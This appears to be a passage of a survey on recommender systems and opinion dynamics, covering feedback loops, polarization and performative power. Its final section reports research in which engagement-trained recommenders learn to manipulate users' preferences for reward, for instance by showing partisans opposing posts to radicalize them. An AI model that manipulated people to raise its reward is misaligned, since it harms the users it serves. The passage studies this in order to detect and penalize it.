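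More randomness reduces the shift but also reduces clicks. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.25 lowers the supportive outcome from 0.60 to 0.40 and the click rate from 77% to 60%. The shift from the random-feed baseline falls by 44%, but the recommender's extra clicks fall by 63%. Stubbornness also reduces the shift, which halves if $\alpha$ rises to 0.45 and $\gamma$ stays the same. With no stubbornness, every user ends up near −0.9 or 0.9.

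### Preferences without an anchor

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in an item as a number with no upper or lower limit. The paper calls interest weakly degenerate if its distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any given bound, even if it keeps coming back. Interest is strongly degenerate if that distance eventually stays beyond any given bound.

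The two main theorems concern an item that the system keeps showing forever. Weak degeneracy follows if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below, provided a technical continuity condition also holds. A random walk that is equally likely to go up or down meets these conditions, so weak degeneracy is not evidence that a recommender reinforces anything. The stricter conditions for strong degeneracy are that each step has a bounded size and that, once interest is very high or very low, it moves further out on average by at least some fixed amount per step.

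If interest behaves this way, a recommender with a fixed catalog can only change how fast the interest degenerates. In a simulation with 100 items, five of them shown at each step, every system that used information about the user's interests quickly narrowed to five items. Interest also degenerated under random recommendations, but more slowly. If every item moves interest by equal steps, a system that always shows the same five items changes the user's interests about 4.5 times as fast as one that picks items at random, according to the formulas of Jiang and her co-authors.

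Exploration sometimes sped up degeneration. When the researchers added small random errors to a recommender with perfect information about the user's interests, the errors uncovered items whose appeal grew faster. Only larger errors slowed degeneration.

The theorem on strong degeneracy doesn't apply to people whose interest returns to a resting level. Jiang and colleagues show that in a simple linear model without noise, such interest stays bounded no matter how often the item appears. The user in Rossi's model is like this, because their innate opinion keeps pulling them back. Repeating an article therefore shifts their opinion by only a limited amount, unlike in Jiang's simulation, where the shift keeps growing as an item is repeated.

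Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, follow a whole preference vector $p$. They give preferences and items length 1, so only the direction matters. After the system shows item $q$, the new preference is

$$p + \eta\,(p\cdot q)\,q$$

rescaled to length 1, where $\eta$ sets how strongly people respond. If the user likes the item ($p\cdot q>0$), their preference moves toward it. If they dislike it, their preference moves away.

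Dean and Morgenstern prove that showing a user the same item forever makes their preferences converge to that item if they initially liked it at all, and to its exact opposite if they disliked it. This happens quickly. With $\eta=0.5$, an affinity $p\cdot q$ of 0.60 rises to 0.75 after one viewing and 0.86 after two.

A recommender can therefore look good very easily. The best possible score is 1 per step, and in this example the total shortfall from a perfect record is about 0.92, however long the period. The system only needs to learn whether the user leans toward liking an item, and can then keep recommending it while the user's preferences shift toward it. Dean and Morgenstern point out that a system can do well under these dynamics while learning very little about people. High engagement is therefore poor evidence that a recommender has found what its users wanted.

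The effect on a population depends on whether recommendations are personalized. If everyone sees the same item, some people converge to it and the rest converge to its opposite. In the linear averaging example, a broadcast narrowed opinions because nobody moved away from what they heard. If each user sees their own favorite item, preferences gather around many items. People near the same item lose their differences, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. They distinguish this from polarization because variety is lost locally and the population need not split into two camps.

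Their users have no innate preferences, don't influence each other and never get bored. Boredom would work against the loop, and Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations.

### Recommenders in a social network

*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale et al., 2024) adds the recommender to a Friedkin–Johnsen network as one more node. Opinions run from 0 to 1. At each step the recommender sends the same item to all the users it reaches, and it is designed to minimize the sum of squared distances between the item's position and the users' opinions.

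The paper compares a simple recommender, which sends an item matching the current average opinion, with a planning recommender, which uses exact information about how users influence each other to look 50 steps ahead. In 1,000 simulated networks of 20 users, planning brought only a small advantage. In the sparsest networks, the average user's opinion ended up 0.5% away from where it would have been without a recommender, but the largest shift was more than 90% under either method. These percentages are relative to the user's own opinion, so a move from 0.010 to 0.019 counts as 90%, and the largest shifts may be small in absolute terms.

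The effect was clearer in a smaller example with six users. One is a radical who holds opinion 0 and never changes. The other five start between 0.59 and 0.83, have very little stubbornness and give the radical's opinion no weight. But the recommender gives the radical the same weight as everyone else. The average of the six starting opinions is 0.585, so the simple recommender's first item lies below the opinions of all five. Because the radical won't move, a single item can suit all six users only if the other five move toward the radical. Both recommenders pushed them that way. The planning one ended with a 57% lower loss than the simple one and caused a 24.9% larger average shift in opinion.

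Whether this is polarization depends on the definition. *Towards Consensus* measures polarization as the sum of squared distances from the mean opinion. For any set of opinions, that sum is also the lowest possible cost, which a recommender reaches by recommending the item at the mean. By this measure, the planning recommender therefore left opinions at least 57% less polarized than the simple one, and it did so by radicalizing moderate people. Sprenger and colleagues also prove that under both methods, final opinions stay within the range of the initial ones, so these recommenders can spread an extreme opinion that somebody already holds but can't create a new one.

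In *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* by Chen, Dai and colleagues (2024), the system recommends people instead of items. Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1 on each of $m$ topics. The system connects two users if their similarity reaches a threshold $\epsilon$, and each user then averages their own opinions with those of everyone they are connected to. If similarity is measured by distance, this is a bounded confidence model on several topics at once, in which the platform sets how far apart two users' opinions can be before they stop influencing each other.

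As in ordinary bounded confidence, users always end in consensus or in separate clusters. For the version that measures similarity by the angle between two users' opinion vectors, Chen and colleagues prove that the largest angle between any two users never grows. For the distance version, the number of clusters can't exceed the number of users or

$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{1-\epsilon}+1\right\rfloor^{m}$$

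The printed theorem omits the exponent, but its proof requires it. With three topics, the formula gives 27 at a threshold of 0.5 and 216 at 0.8. The researchers also ran simulations starting from the ratings of 14 users of Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses. At the strictest threshold, no one's opinions changed. A looser threshold produced several groups whose members agreed with each other, and the loosest produced consensus.

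This recommender doesn't maximize engagement, so the result applies to recommenders that do only if people react more to those who agree with them. That tendency would give a platform a reason to set a strict threshold.

Chen's group then tried to steer the population with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program controlled two planted accounts but not the recommender. Over 20 steps, it brought eight users close to a target opinion on three topics, with an average deviation of 0.094 in the distance version and 0.110 in the angle version. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate plans, reached 0.143 and 0.157 with far fewer iterations. The threshold in these tests was only 0.2, so in the distance version users saw accounts up to 80% of the maximum distance away. Under a strict threshold,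 the planted accounts would first have to resemble the people they were meant to influence.

### How much engagement can an objective reward?

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, approach the problem from the designer's side. They ask which objectives a platform could give a recommender without destabilizing opinions. Their users respond to neighbors, to their own innate opinions, to their views on related topics and to the recommendations. The recommender minimizes a cost that adds up over an unlimited future. For one user with opinion $x$ who sees content at position $u$, the terms are:

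| Term | Formula | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | $-w_E\,xu$ | Rewards content on the user's side, more so when both are extreme |
| Polarization | $w_P\,x^2$ | Penalizes distance from neutral |
| Drift | $w_D\,(x-x_{eq})^2$ | Penalizes distance from $x_{eq}$, where the opinion would settle without the recommender |
| Exposure | $w_X\,u^2$ | Penalizes strong content |
| Smoothness | $w_F\,(u-u')^2$ for each neighbor, who sees $u'$ | Penalizes showing connected users very different content |

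The polarization term measures extremity, not spread.

Their main condition is

$$w_D+w_P>\frac{w_E^2}{4\,w_X}$$

If the weights differ between users or topics, the condition uses the largest engagement weight and the smallest value of each other weight. When the condition holds, exactly one policy is optimal, and opinions settle under it. For example, if the engagement weight is 2 and the exposure weight is 1, then $2^2/(4\times1)=1$, so the penalties on drift and polarization must add up to more than 1 for the condition to hold.

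The reason is easiest to see for one user on one topic whose innate opinion is neutral, so that $x_{eq}=0$. With those two weights, the cost at each moment is

$$u^2-2xu+(w_D+w_P)\,x^2=(u-x)^2+(w_D+w_P-1)\,x^2$$

The recommender can make the first part zero by matching its content to the user's opinion. If the penalties total 1.5, the remaining part is $0.5x^2$, which penalizes extreme opinions. If they total 0.5, it is $-0.5x^2$, which rewards them.

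But rewarding extreme opinions is not enough to make them grow. The recommender also has to keep the user there against the pull of their innate opinion. In Mariano and Frasca's model, this user's opinion changes at the rate

$$\dot x=-a\,x+(u-x)$$

where $a$ is the strength of the anchoring. Holding the opinion at $x$ requires content at $(1+a)x$, which is more extreme than the user. Substituting this into the cost gives

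$$(a^2+w_D+w_P-1)\,x^2$$

Suppose the penalties total 0.5, so the condition fails. With $a=1$, keeping a user at an extreme opinion $x$ still lowers the recommender's payoff by $0.5x^2$ per unit of time. The optimal recommender shows content about 29% more extreme than the user's current opinion, but the opinion still returns to neutral, at a rate of 0.71 rather than the rate of 1 without a recommender. With $a=0.5$, keeping the user at $x$ raises the payoff by $0.25x^2$ per unit of time, which is 25 at $x=10$ and 2,500 at $x=100$. Every policy can therefore be improved on, and no optimum exists. The model places no limits on opinions; on a real scale, the recommender would push people to the ends. Mariano and Frasca's condition is therefore sufficient for opinions to be stable, but not necessary.

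The paper gives three examples of failure, each with one user who has opinions on two topics. In one, an optimal policy exists, but it makes the user's opinions grow without limit. In another, the engagement weight is 6 and the exposure weight is 1, so the penalties on each topic must exceed 9, but they are 8 on one topic and 10 on the other, and no optimal policy exists.

The remaining example puts the penalties exactly at the threshold. It has one topic, an engagement weight of 6, an exposure weight of 1 and penalties of 9, so the cost is $(u-3x)^2$. The recommender can reduce this to zero by always showing content three times as extreme as the user's opinion. With $a=1$, the opinion then grows exponentially while the cost stays at zero.

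A platform that optimizes only for engagement sets both penalties to zero, which violates the condition whenever the engagement weight is positive. In the one-user example with weights of 2 and 1, stability then depends entirely on the user's anchoring strength, which must be above 1.

### Does engagement cause polarization?

Whether extreme opinions raise engagement in a model depends largely on how the model defines engagement. Rossi's and Mariano's models both multiply the user's opinion by the content's position, so an extremist who sees extreme content is more engaged than a moderate who sees moderate content. Rossi's news site has no moderate articles at all. In Sprenger's model, engagement depends on the distance between the user's opinion and the content's position, so a moderate who sees a perfectly matching item is as engaged as any user can be. These definitions are assumptions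 about what makes people click, and only data on real users can test them.

The result also depends on the starting population and the baseline. The table shows the variance of long-run average opinions in two large groups of separate users, calculated using Rossi's formula with the same weights as before.

| Innate opinions | Variance of innate opinions | With random articles | With the click-driven feed |
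|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Half at −1, half at 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The feed splits a neutral population into two camps, at −0.45 and 0.45. A population that was already divided ends up slightly less polarized than it began, but much more polarized than it would be with random articles. A researcher studying the divided population would find no harm if they compared opinions before and after, but would attribute most of the remaining division to the recommender if they compared it with a random feed.

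Rossi's result requires both confirmation bias and a lack of exploration. If clicks didn't depend on opinions, every feed would have a click rate of 50%, and only lucky streaks could tilt a feed toward one side. Fully random articles would also remove the tilt. In Jiang's model, random recommendations only delay the outcome, because nothing pulls interest back. Weak anchoring therefore seems to be the more basic problem. If people are strongly anchored to their original opinions, even a recommender that never explores can shift them only by a limited amount.

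Davidson and Ye's *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System* (2025) extends Rossi's model so that opinions can move toward the middle. It simulates 500 users scrolling through 21 items whose positions are evenly spaced from −1 to 1. Users are partly anchored to their initial opinions, and the recommender combines what each user has liked or watched with what is popular overall. In the run they present, an item at 0.1 went viral and gained over 100,000 more likes than any other. By the end, opinions had gathered between 0 and 0.2.

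By then the recommender was showing everyone the same item, so its recommendations were largely no longer personalized. The viral items in Davidson and Ye's simulations were always neutral or nearly so, perhaps because people on both sides find such items acceptable. They would expect an extreme viral item to radicalize the population rather than gather opinions around the middle.

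## Can individuals be moved while the population's opinions look unchanged?

An opinion distribution doesn't record who holds which opinion, so it stays the same if Ana (at −0.6) and Chloe (at 0.9) swap opinions. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) shows that a simple engagement-maximizing recommender can similarly change individuals' opinions in a large population while leaving the distribution nearly unchanged.

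### Measuring the two shifts

The individual shift is the average distance each person's opinion has moved. In the trade, Ana and Chloe each move 1.5 and Ben stays at 0, so the individual shift is 1.0. The distributional shift is how much the population's overall spread of opinions has changed, regardless of who holds which opinion. Lanzetti and colleagues measure it with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement per person, on average, that would turn the old distribution into the new one. For opinions on a single scale, this is the average gap between the old and new opinions when both lists are sorted and matched in order. After the trade the sorted lists are identical, so the distance is 0.

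Most changes fall in between. Suppose Ana moves from −0.6 to 0.1, Ben moves from 0 to −0.5 and Chloe stays at 0.9. They move 0.4 on average, but the sorted opinions change by an average of only 0.07, from (−0.6, 0, 0.9) to (−0.5, 0.1, 0.9).

The general formula for two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is

$$W_p(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\min_{\gamma}\int |x-y|^p\,d\gamma(x,y)\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all the ways of matching old opinions with new ones. With $p=1$ the formula averages plain distances. With $p=2$ it gives a root mean square, which counts long moves more heavily. Matching each person's old opinion with their own new one is always an option, so the distributional shift can never exceed the individual shift when both use the same $p$.

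### A recommender that repeats what worked

Users follow the same rule as in Rossi's model, except that content can take any position instead of only −1 or 1:

$$x_{k+1}=\alpha x_0+\beta x_k+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,u_k$$

The recommended item has position $u_k$, users start at their innate opinion $x_0$, and all users have the same stubbornness $\alpha$ and the same $\beta$. The recommender observes only the reward, which is higher the closer the item is to the user's opinion. It begins with a random item from a fixed distribution of content. Then it repeats whichever item has earned the most reward from that user so far, except that every $T$ steps it tries a new random item.

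As users adapt to what they see, exploration becomes less likely to succeed. A new item replaces the old one only if it lies closer to the user's current opinion. If content is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the user is not near either end, the chance of that equals the distance between the user's opinion and the current item. For example, if a user with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.7$ is 0.5 away from the item, the chance is 50%. After four more steps with the same item, the distance is 0.12 and the chance is 12%. A system that explores rarely therefore tends to keep its early choices, even though it made them at random.

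Every exploration can succeed or fail, so the number of possible histories doubles with each one, and solving the problem exactly soon becomes impractical. Lanzetti and colleagues solve the two extreme cases.

If the recommender explores only once, at the start, each user sees the same random item $u_0$ forever. Their opinion approaches

$$\eta\,x_0+(1-\eta)\,u_0,\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

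With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.7$, $\eta$ is one third. A user who starts at 0.3 and happens to get an item at −0.9 ends up at −0.5.

If the recommender explores at every step, each user sees a stream of random items that partly cancel out. The population's mean opinion ends up in the same place as before, but the variance is smaller:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu)=\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_0)+\frac{(1-\alpha-\beta)^2}{1-\beta^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\rho)$$

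where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of initial opinions and $\rho$ is the distribution of items. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the items' combined contribution to opinions also approaches a bell curve, whatever the shape of $\rho$. In one simulation with $\alpha=0$, $\beta=0.8$ and exploration every third step, the items clustered around −1 and 1. Opinions began evenly spread and nevertheless gathered in a single, roughly bell-shaped hump, so a catalog with two camps did not produce two camps of users.

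### The Gaussian example

Now let initial opinions and items follow the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the recommender explores once, final opinions are also normal, with standard deviation $\sqrt{\eta^2+(1-\eta)^2}$. The Wasserstein distance with $p=2$ between two normal distributions with the same mean is the difference between their standard deviations, so

$$\text{distributional shift}=1-\sqrt{\eta^2+(1-\eta)^2},\qquad \text{individual shift}=\sqrt2\,(1-\eta)$$

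For $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.7$, the distribution moves by about 0.25, while the root-mean-square individual shift is about 0.94. For $\alpha=0$, each person's final opinion is the item they received. The items have the same distribution as the initial opinions, so the distribution doesn't move. But individuals shift by about 1.41, as if each had adopted the opinion of a randomly chosen person.

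The table gives both shifts for several values of $\alpha$, with $\beta=0.7$ throughout.

| $\alpha$ | Exploring once: distribution | Exploring once: individuals | Exploring every step: distribution | Exploring every step: individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

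At $\alpha=0.3$ the recommendations have no weight, so no opinions move. When the recommender explores once, populations with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.2$ end up with the same opinion distribution, although individuals have moved twice as far at $\alpha=0.1$. The two populations therefore could not be distinguished by polling current opinions, however large the poll.

Exploring at every step narrows the gap between how much individuals move and how much the distribution moves. Individuals move less, and the distribution moves more because opinions bunch together. But the recommender keeps showing random items, so individual opinions keep moving even after the distribution has settled. At $\alpha=0$, the same person's opinions at two distant times differ by about 0.59.

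### Where the gap appears and disappears

Lanzetti and colleagues used simulations to study the cases between the extremes. They set $\alpha$ to 0, 0.1 or 0.2, varied $\beta$ from 0 to $1-\alpha$ and $T$ from 1 to 21, and ran 20 rounds of exploration each time. Initial opinions were evenly spread from −2 to 2, and items followed a standard normal distribution. For small $\alpha$, the settings with the largest individual shifts had the smallest distributional shifts, and vice versa. This contrast weakened as $\alpha$ rose and eventually disappeared.

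The published results scale each kind of shift by its own maximum, so they show where each is large but not how the two compare in size. According to the exact solution, with $\alpha=0$ and a single exploration, the distribution in this setup moves by 0.24 and the average person by 1.25.

Such a gap requires content that roughly resembles the population. In another simulation, 5,000 users started out evenly spread between 0 and 2, while the items were centered on 0. Most users moved down, and the distribution moved with them. The distributional shift is always at least as large as the change in the mean, so an accurate enough poll will detect a recommender that pushes everyone the same way, though it can miss movements in opposite directions.

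### What polls can miss

Lanzetti and colleagues conclude that stable survey results, including those from exit polls, don't prove that a recommender has left people's beliefs unchanged. Most opinion polls are cross-sectional and question a new sample each time, while a panel questions the same people repeatedly. *Longitudinal Surveys* (Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf, 2020) explains that repeated cross-sections reveal only net change, such as the overall rise in the number of employed workers, whereas a panel also reveals gross change, such as how many people found jobs and how many lost them.

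Many individuals can evidently change sides while the totals stay stable. According to the British Election Study's *Explaining Voter Volatility* (2019), the parties' vote shares changed by similar amounts at the British elections of 1966 and 2001, but voters were twice as likely to have switched parties in 2001. Prospect's *Welcome to the age of the political swinger* (2019) notes that the 2001 switches largely cancelled out. Nothing suggests that a recommender caused them, and a vote is a much cruder measure than an opinion.

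Panels lose members over time, and people give inconsistent answers. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey whose panels interviewed people three times, about two years apart. People's third answer should resemble the second more than the first if their changes last, but should resemble both equally if they vary around a fixed disposition. The fixed-disposition model fit better in 71% of 536 comparisons and the lasting-change model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to conflicting evidence from longer-running panels, which do find attitude changes after major life transitions.

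When people answer the same question inconsistently, their opinions seem to change while the population's distribution stays the same. Real changes of opinion that cancel out would look just like this, and two interviews per person can't distinguish the two explanations. A third helps, but researchers also need a comparison group to separate the recommender's effect from other influences.

Even a randomized experiment doesn't reveal individual shifts by itself, because nobody is in both the treatment group and the control group. *Tightening Causal Bounds via Covariate-Aware Optimal Transport* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common kinds of people. Without the treatment, one kind averages −1 and the other averages 1, and the treatment swaps these averages. The treatment and control groups then have identical distributions, so the results are consistent with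 nobody having changed. If researchers record which kind each person is, they can infer that the mean squared change is at least 4, which corresponds to a typical change of 2.

Initial opinions can serve the same purpose. In the Gaussian example, people's opinions don't change without a recommender, so an experiment that recorded everyone's initial opinion would recover the full shift of 1.41.

### Performative power

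Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure that counts opposite movements instead of letting them cancel. Performative power is the largest average change that a platform can cause in its users:

$$P=\sup_{f}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E\,d\big(z_i,\,z_i^{f}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of users, and $f$ can be any action open to the platform. The data $z_i$ describe user $i$ as things stand, and $z_i^{f}$ describes the same user if the platform took action $f$. The distance between the two is $d$, and $\mathbb E$ averages over chance. The investigator chooses which data to include and how to measure distance. For this topic, $z_i$ would be a person's opinion. In the Gaussian example with $\alpha=0.1$, switching on the recommender moves the average person by about 0.75, so the platform's performative power over opinions is at least 0.75. The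 distribution moves by only 0.20. (These figures average plain distances, so they are lower than the root-mean-square figures above.)

Hardt and colleagues prove that no available action can move the distribution by more than $P$, because each person before the action can be matched with the same person after it. A platform with low performative power therefore can't change the distribution much, but the distribution can also stay stable when performative power is high.

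Low power also leaves a firm little to gain from steering. If a firm trains its prediction model on existing data and ignores how users will react, its loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most $4LP$, where $P$ is the firm's power and $L$ measures how sharply the loss responds to changes in users' data. In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues find that a firm's power is greatest when it can tailor its decisions to each user. Competition between two firms offering interchangeable services can reduce that power to zero.

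Testing any single action gives a lower bound on $P$, so an experimenter doesn't have to find the platform's most powerful action. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) did this for clicks in online search and found that moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%. Opinions are harder to measure than clicks. Hardt and colleagues' method of estimating power from the position of items on a page also assumes that what one user sees doesn't affect other users, which is doubtful for opinions because people talk to each other.

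### How much depends on the simplifications?

The users in Lanzetti's model never talk to each other either. Lanzetti and colleagues argue that users influence one another through the recommender, for example when it bases one person's recommendations on what similar people liked. Leaving out direct contact is still hard to accept for a network where people follow and answer each other, and including it changes the result. In the Gaussian example with $\alpha=0$, $\beta=0.7$ and a single exploration, if half of the 0.7 weight goes to the population's average opinion instead of the person's own, the distribution narrows by 0.54, enough to show up in a poll, while individuals shift by 1.10. The baseline also changes, because without a recommender these people would have reached complete agreement. All their remaining disagreement therefore comes from the recommender.

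*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) proves that, in a model where content creators also adapt to their audiences, stronger social ties weaken the effect of recommended content on final opinions.

The population's distribution of opinions can stay the same even when people have different parameters. If half of the population has $\alpha=0$ and the other half ignores recommendations, the distribution still doesn't move, while the half that listens shifts by 1.41. This holds only if whether people listen is unrelated to their opinions. If only people with opinions below 0 listen, the population's mean rises by 0.40, and a poll would reveal the change.

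The recommender is also unrealistically crude, because its first recommendation is unrelated to the user. If the first item had a correlation of 0.9 with the user's initial opinion, the distribution of opinions would still not change at $\alpha=0$, but the individual shift would fall from 1.41 to 0.45. Real platforms have a good deal of data about their users, so 1.41 probably overstates how far individuals move while the distribution stays the same.

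Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, criticize Lanzetti's model for assuming that users passively accept every recommendation. In their model, a user becomes less likely to click each time they find that their opinion has drifted too far from their innate one. If the content and the neighbors' opinions stay far enough from that innate opinion, the chance of a click approaches zero and the recommender loses its direct influence, though it can still reach the user through neighbors who keep clicking. Clicking less in response to drift also requires people to notice the drift, which is difficult when it is gradual.

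### Is it a harm if the totals stay the same?

One can reasonably argue that reshuffling is harmless, because elections and public policy respond mainly to how many people hold each view, not who holds it. People have also always picked up opinions by accident, such as from the newspaper their parents bought.

But a stable total can hide politically important changes. At the 2017 British election, an unusually large share of Labour and Conservative voters switched to the other party. The British Election Study says this contributed to a surprising geographic spread of both parties' votes, with the Conservatives winning Mansfield and Labour winning Canterbury. Polls that report each question separately can also miss changes in how opinions on different questions are related. If people's views on taxes and immigration become more closely correlated, the population can split into two camps while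 the totals on both questions stay the same.

Whether an individual is worse off depends on how their opinion changed. Someone who has moved from a well-informed view to a badly informed one is worse off, even if someone else has moved the opposite way. Performative power can't be used to identify this harm, because it counts a move toward the truth the same as a move away from it. Hardt and colleagues caution that "harm and power are two distinct normative concepts".

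The platform's power over opinions may be the more serious concern. In Lanzetti's model with $\alpha=0$ and a single exploration, opinions end up with the same distribution as the recommended items, so the distribution of opinions stays unchanged only if the items already match it. If the platform chose items with a mean of 0.5, the population's mean opinion would move to 0.5. Unchanged polls would therefore reflect the platform's choice of content and would not measure how well its users resist influence.

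## When does a system learn to change what users want, and how can that be penalized?

The click-driven feed in Rossi's model shifts people's opinions but cannot learn that doing so can increase later engagement. A system trained to maximize engagement over many steps can learn this. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because the platform has more content for them or because the people who hold them react more strongly or are more predictable. If a system moves users toward such preferences, it gets more engagement afterwards, so training reinforces the recommendations that moved them.

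*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a small example. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system gets a reward of −100 for the first conspiracy video it shows him. But that video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gets +100 for each one after it. If leaving him alone earns 0, the total reward from showing him the videos is −100 after one, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans three or more steps ahead therefore does best by converting Bob, while one that plans a single step ahead does best by leaving him alone.

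In general, a long-horizon recommender maximizes

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the recommendation at step $t$, $\theta_t$ stands for the user's preferences at that moment, and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps that count. The recommendations affect $\theta_t$, and $\theta_t$ determines the score of later recommendations. Carroll and his co-authors prove a result for people with two possible sets of preferences, where the change from one to the other is irreversible. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than the best average available without it, then every optimal policy over a long enough horizon causes the change. The initial cost makes no difference in the end, because the system spreads it over more and more steps.

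A myopic system counts only the next reaction, so it can't gain from a change whose benefits come later. It can still change people, as Jiang's and Dean's models showed. It can also do damage that a longer horizon would prevent. Clickbait earns a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a one-step system shows it and a system that plans further ahead may not. Carroll's group notes that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Under their formal definition, clickbait counts as an incentive to influence, because every optimal one-step policy changes the user. But the myopic system gains nothing from the change itself, unlike the long-horizon system that gains by converting Bob.

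### Tests of the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that making the learning rule myopic can fail to remove the incentive to change what users want. Their term "auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in an algorithm's incoming data caused by its own behavior. A recommender can cause one by changing its users' interests or by driving some kinds of users away, and either can make clicks easier to predict. Krueger et al. call the incentive to cause such a shift *hidden* if the learner behaves as if it were absent, and *revealed* if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training.

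One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its past self. In each round it cooperates or defects. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next, so always defecting earns −0.5 per round, while always cooperating earns 0. The researchers set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect, and with an ordinary training method it almost always did.

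They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners now often cooperated, even though each one's learning rule still ignored the future. Learners that had cooperated earlier were getting higher rewards when they were compared, so the selection step favored them. A company selects in much the same way when it repeatedly tests versions of its ranking and picks between them.

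Even without a selection step and with future rewards switched off, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last action, so it tended to cooperate when earlier cooperation had already put it in a good position, and it counted that benefit toward the value of its current action.

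Krueger and his co-authors also built a toy news recommender in which showing a topic raises a user's interest in it, and people who dislike the top article use the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. The researchers had designed the simulation to allow such shifts, and they found that population-based training increased them, but only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Among less accurate ones, it was associated with smaller shifts. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

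Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender designed to plan ahead. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. This comparison can be made in a simulation but not on a real platform, which can't switch off its effect on people.

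The simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Posts from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. This rule simplifies the findings of studies in which people who saw opposing views on social media became more polarized.

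Under this rule, an indirect strategy can get more clicks. Showing the strong left user thirty left-wing posts would get an expected 12 clicks at the original probability. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise that probability to its maximum, showing them first and left-wing posts afterwards would get about 17. Q-learning found a strategy of this kind. In roughly the first quarter of the session it tested what the user liked, in the second quarter it mostly showed a left-wing user right-wing posts, and in the second half it mostly showed left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on users who had not been part of its training. It simply showed the centrist, whose preferences it couldn't change, what that person liked.

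A much simpler recommender, which chose at random for ten posts and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. That weakens the case that tampering greatly increases reward, though the simple recommender also polarized some users by accident when its random posts came from the opposing side. The learned policy still settled on tampering in repeated training runs. The experiment is evidence that a standard algorithm will find and use such an effect if it exists, but it doesn't show whether real people react this way to opposing posts.

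One proposed remedy is to model the user's preferences at the start and reward the system for satisfying those, even if the user's preferences later change. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a system would serve people badly when their preferences change without the recommender's influence. Someone who develops an interest in politics would keep getting a feed without political content. A better remedy has to distinguish changes the recommender causes from those that would have happened anyway.

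### Predicting a preference shift before deployment

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that, before deploying a new recommender, designers estimate how it would change users' preferences and penalize unwanted shifts during training. This is difficult because a platform never observes preferences. It records only the slate (the set of items it showed) and the item the user chose. In their model, each user has a hidden internal state, which includes the current preference vector $u_t$ and anything else that affects later behavior, such as expectations about future content. The user values an item $x$ at $u_t\cdot x$.

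To infer preferences from choices, the researchers have to assume how one leads to the other. They use a standard rule:

$$P(x\mid s,u)\;\propto\; s(x)\,e^{\beta\,u\cdot x}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the share of the slate made up of items like $x$, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the user picks what they prefer. If a slate contains equal shares of two kinds of item, worth 1 and 0 to the user, the user picks the better kind 73% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 98% at $\beta=4$.

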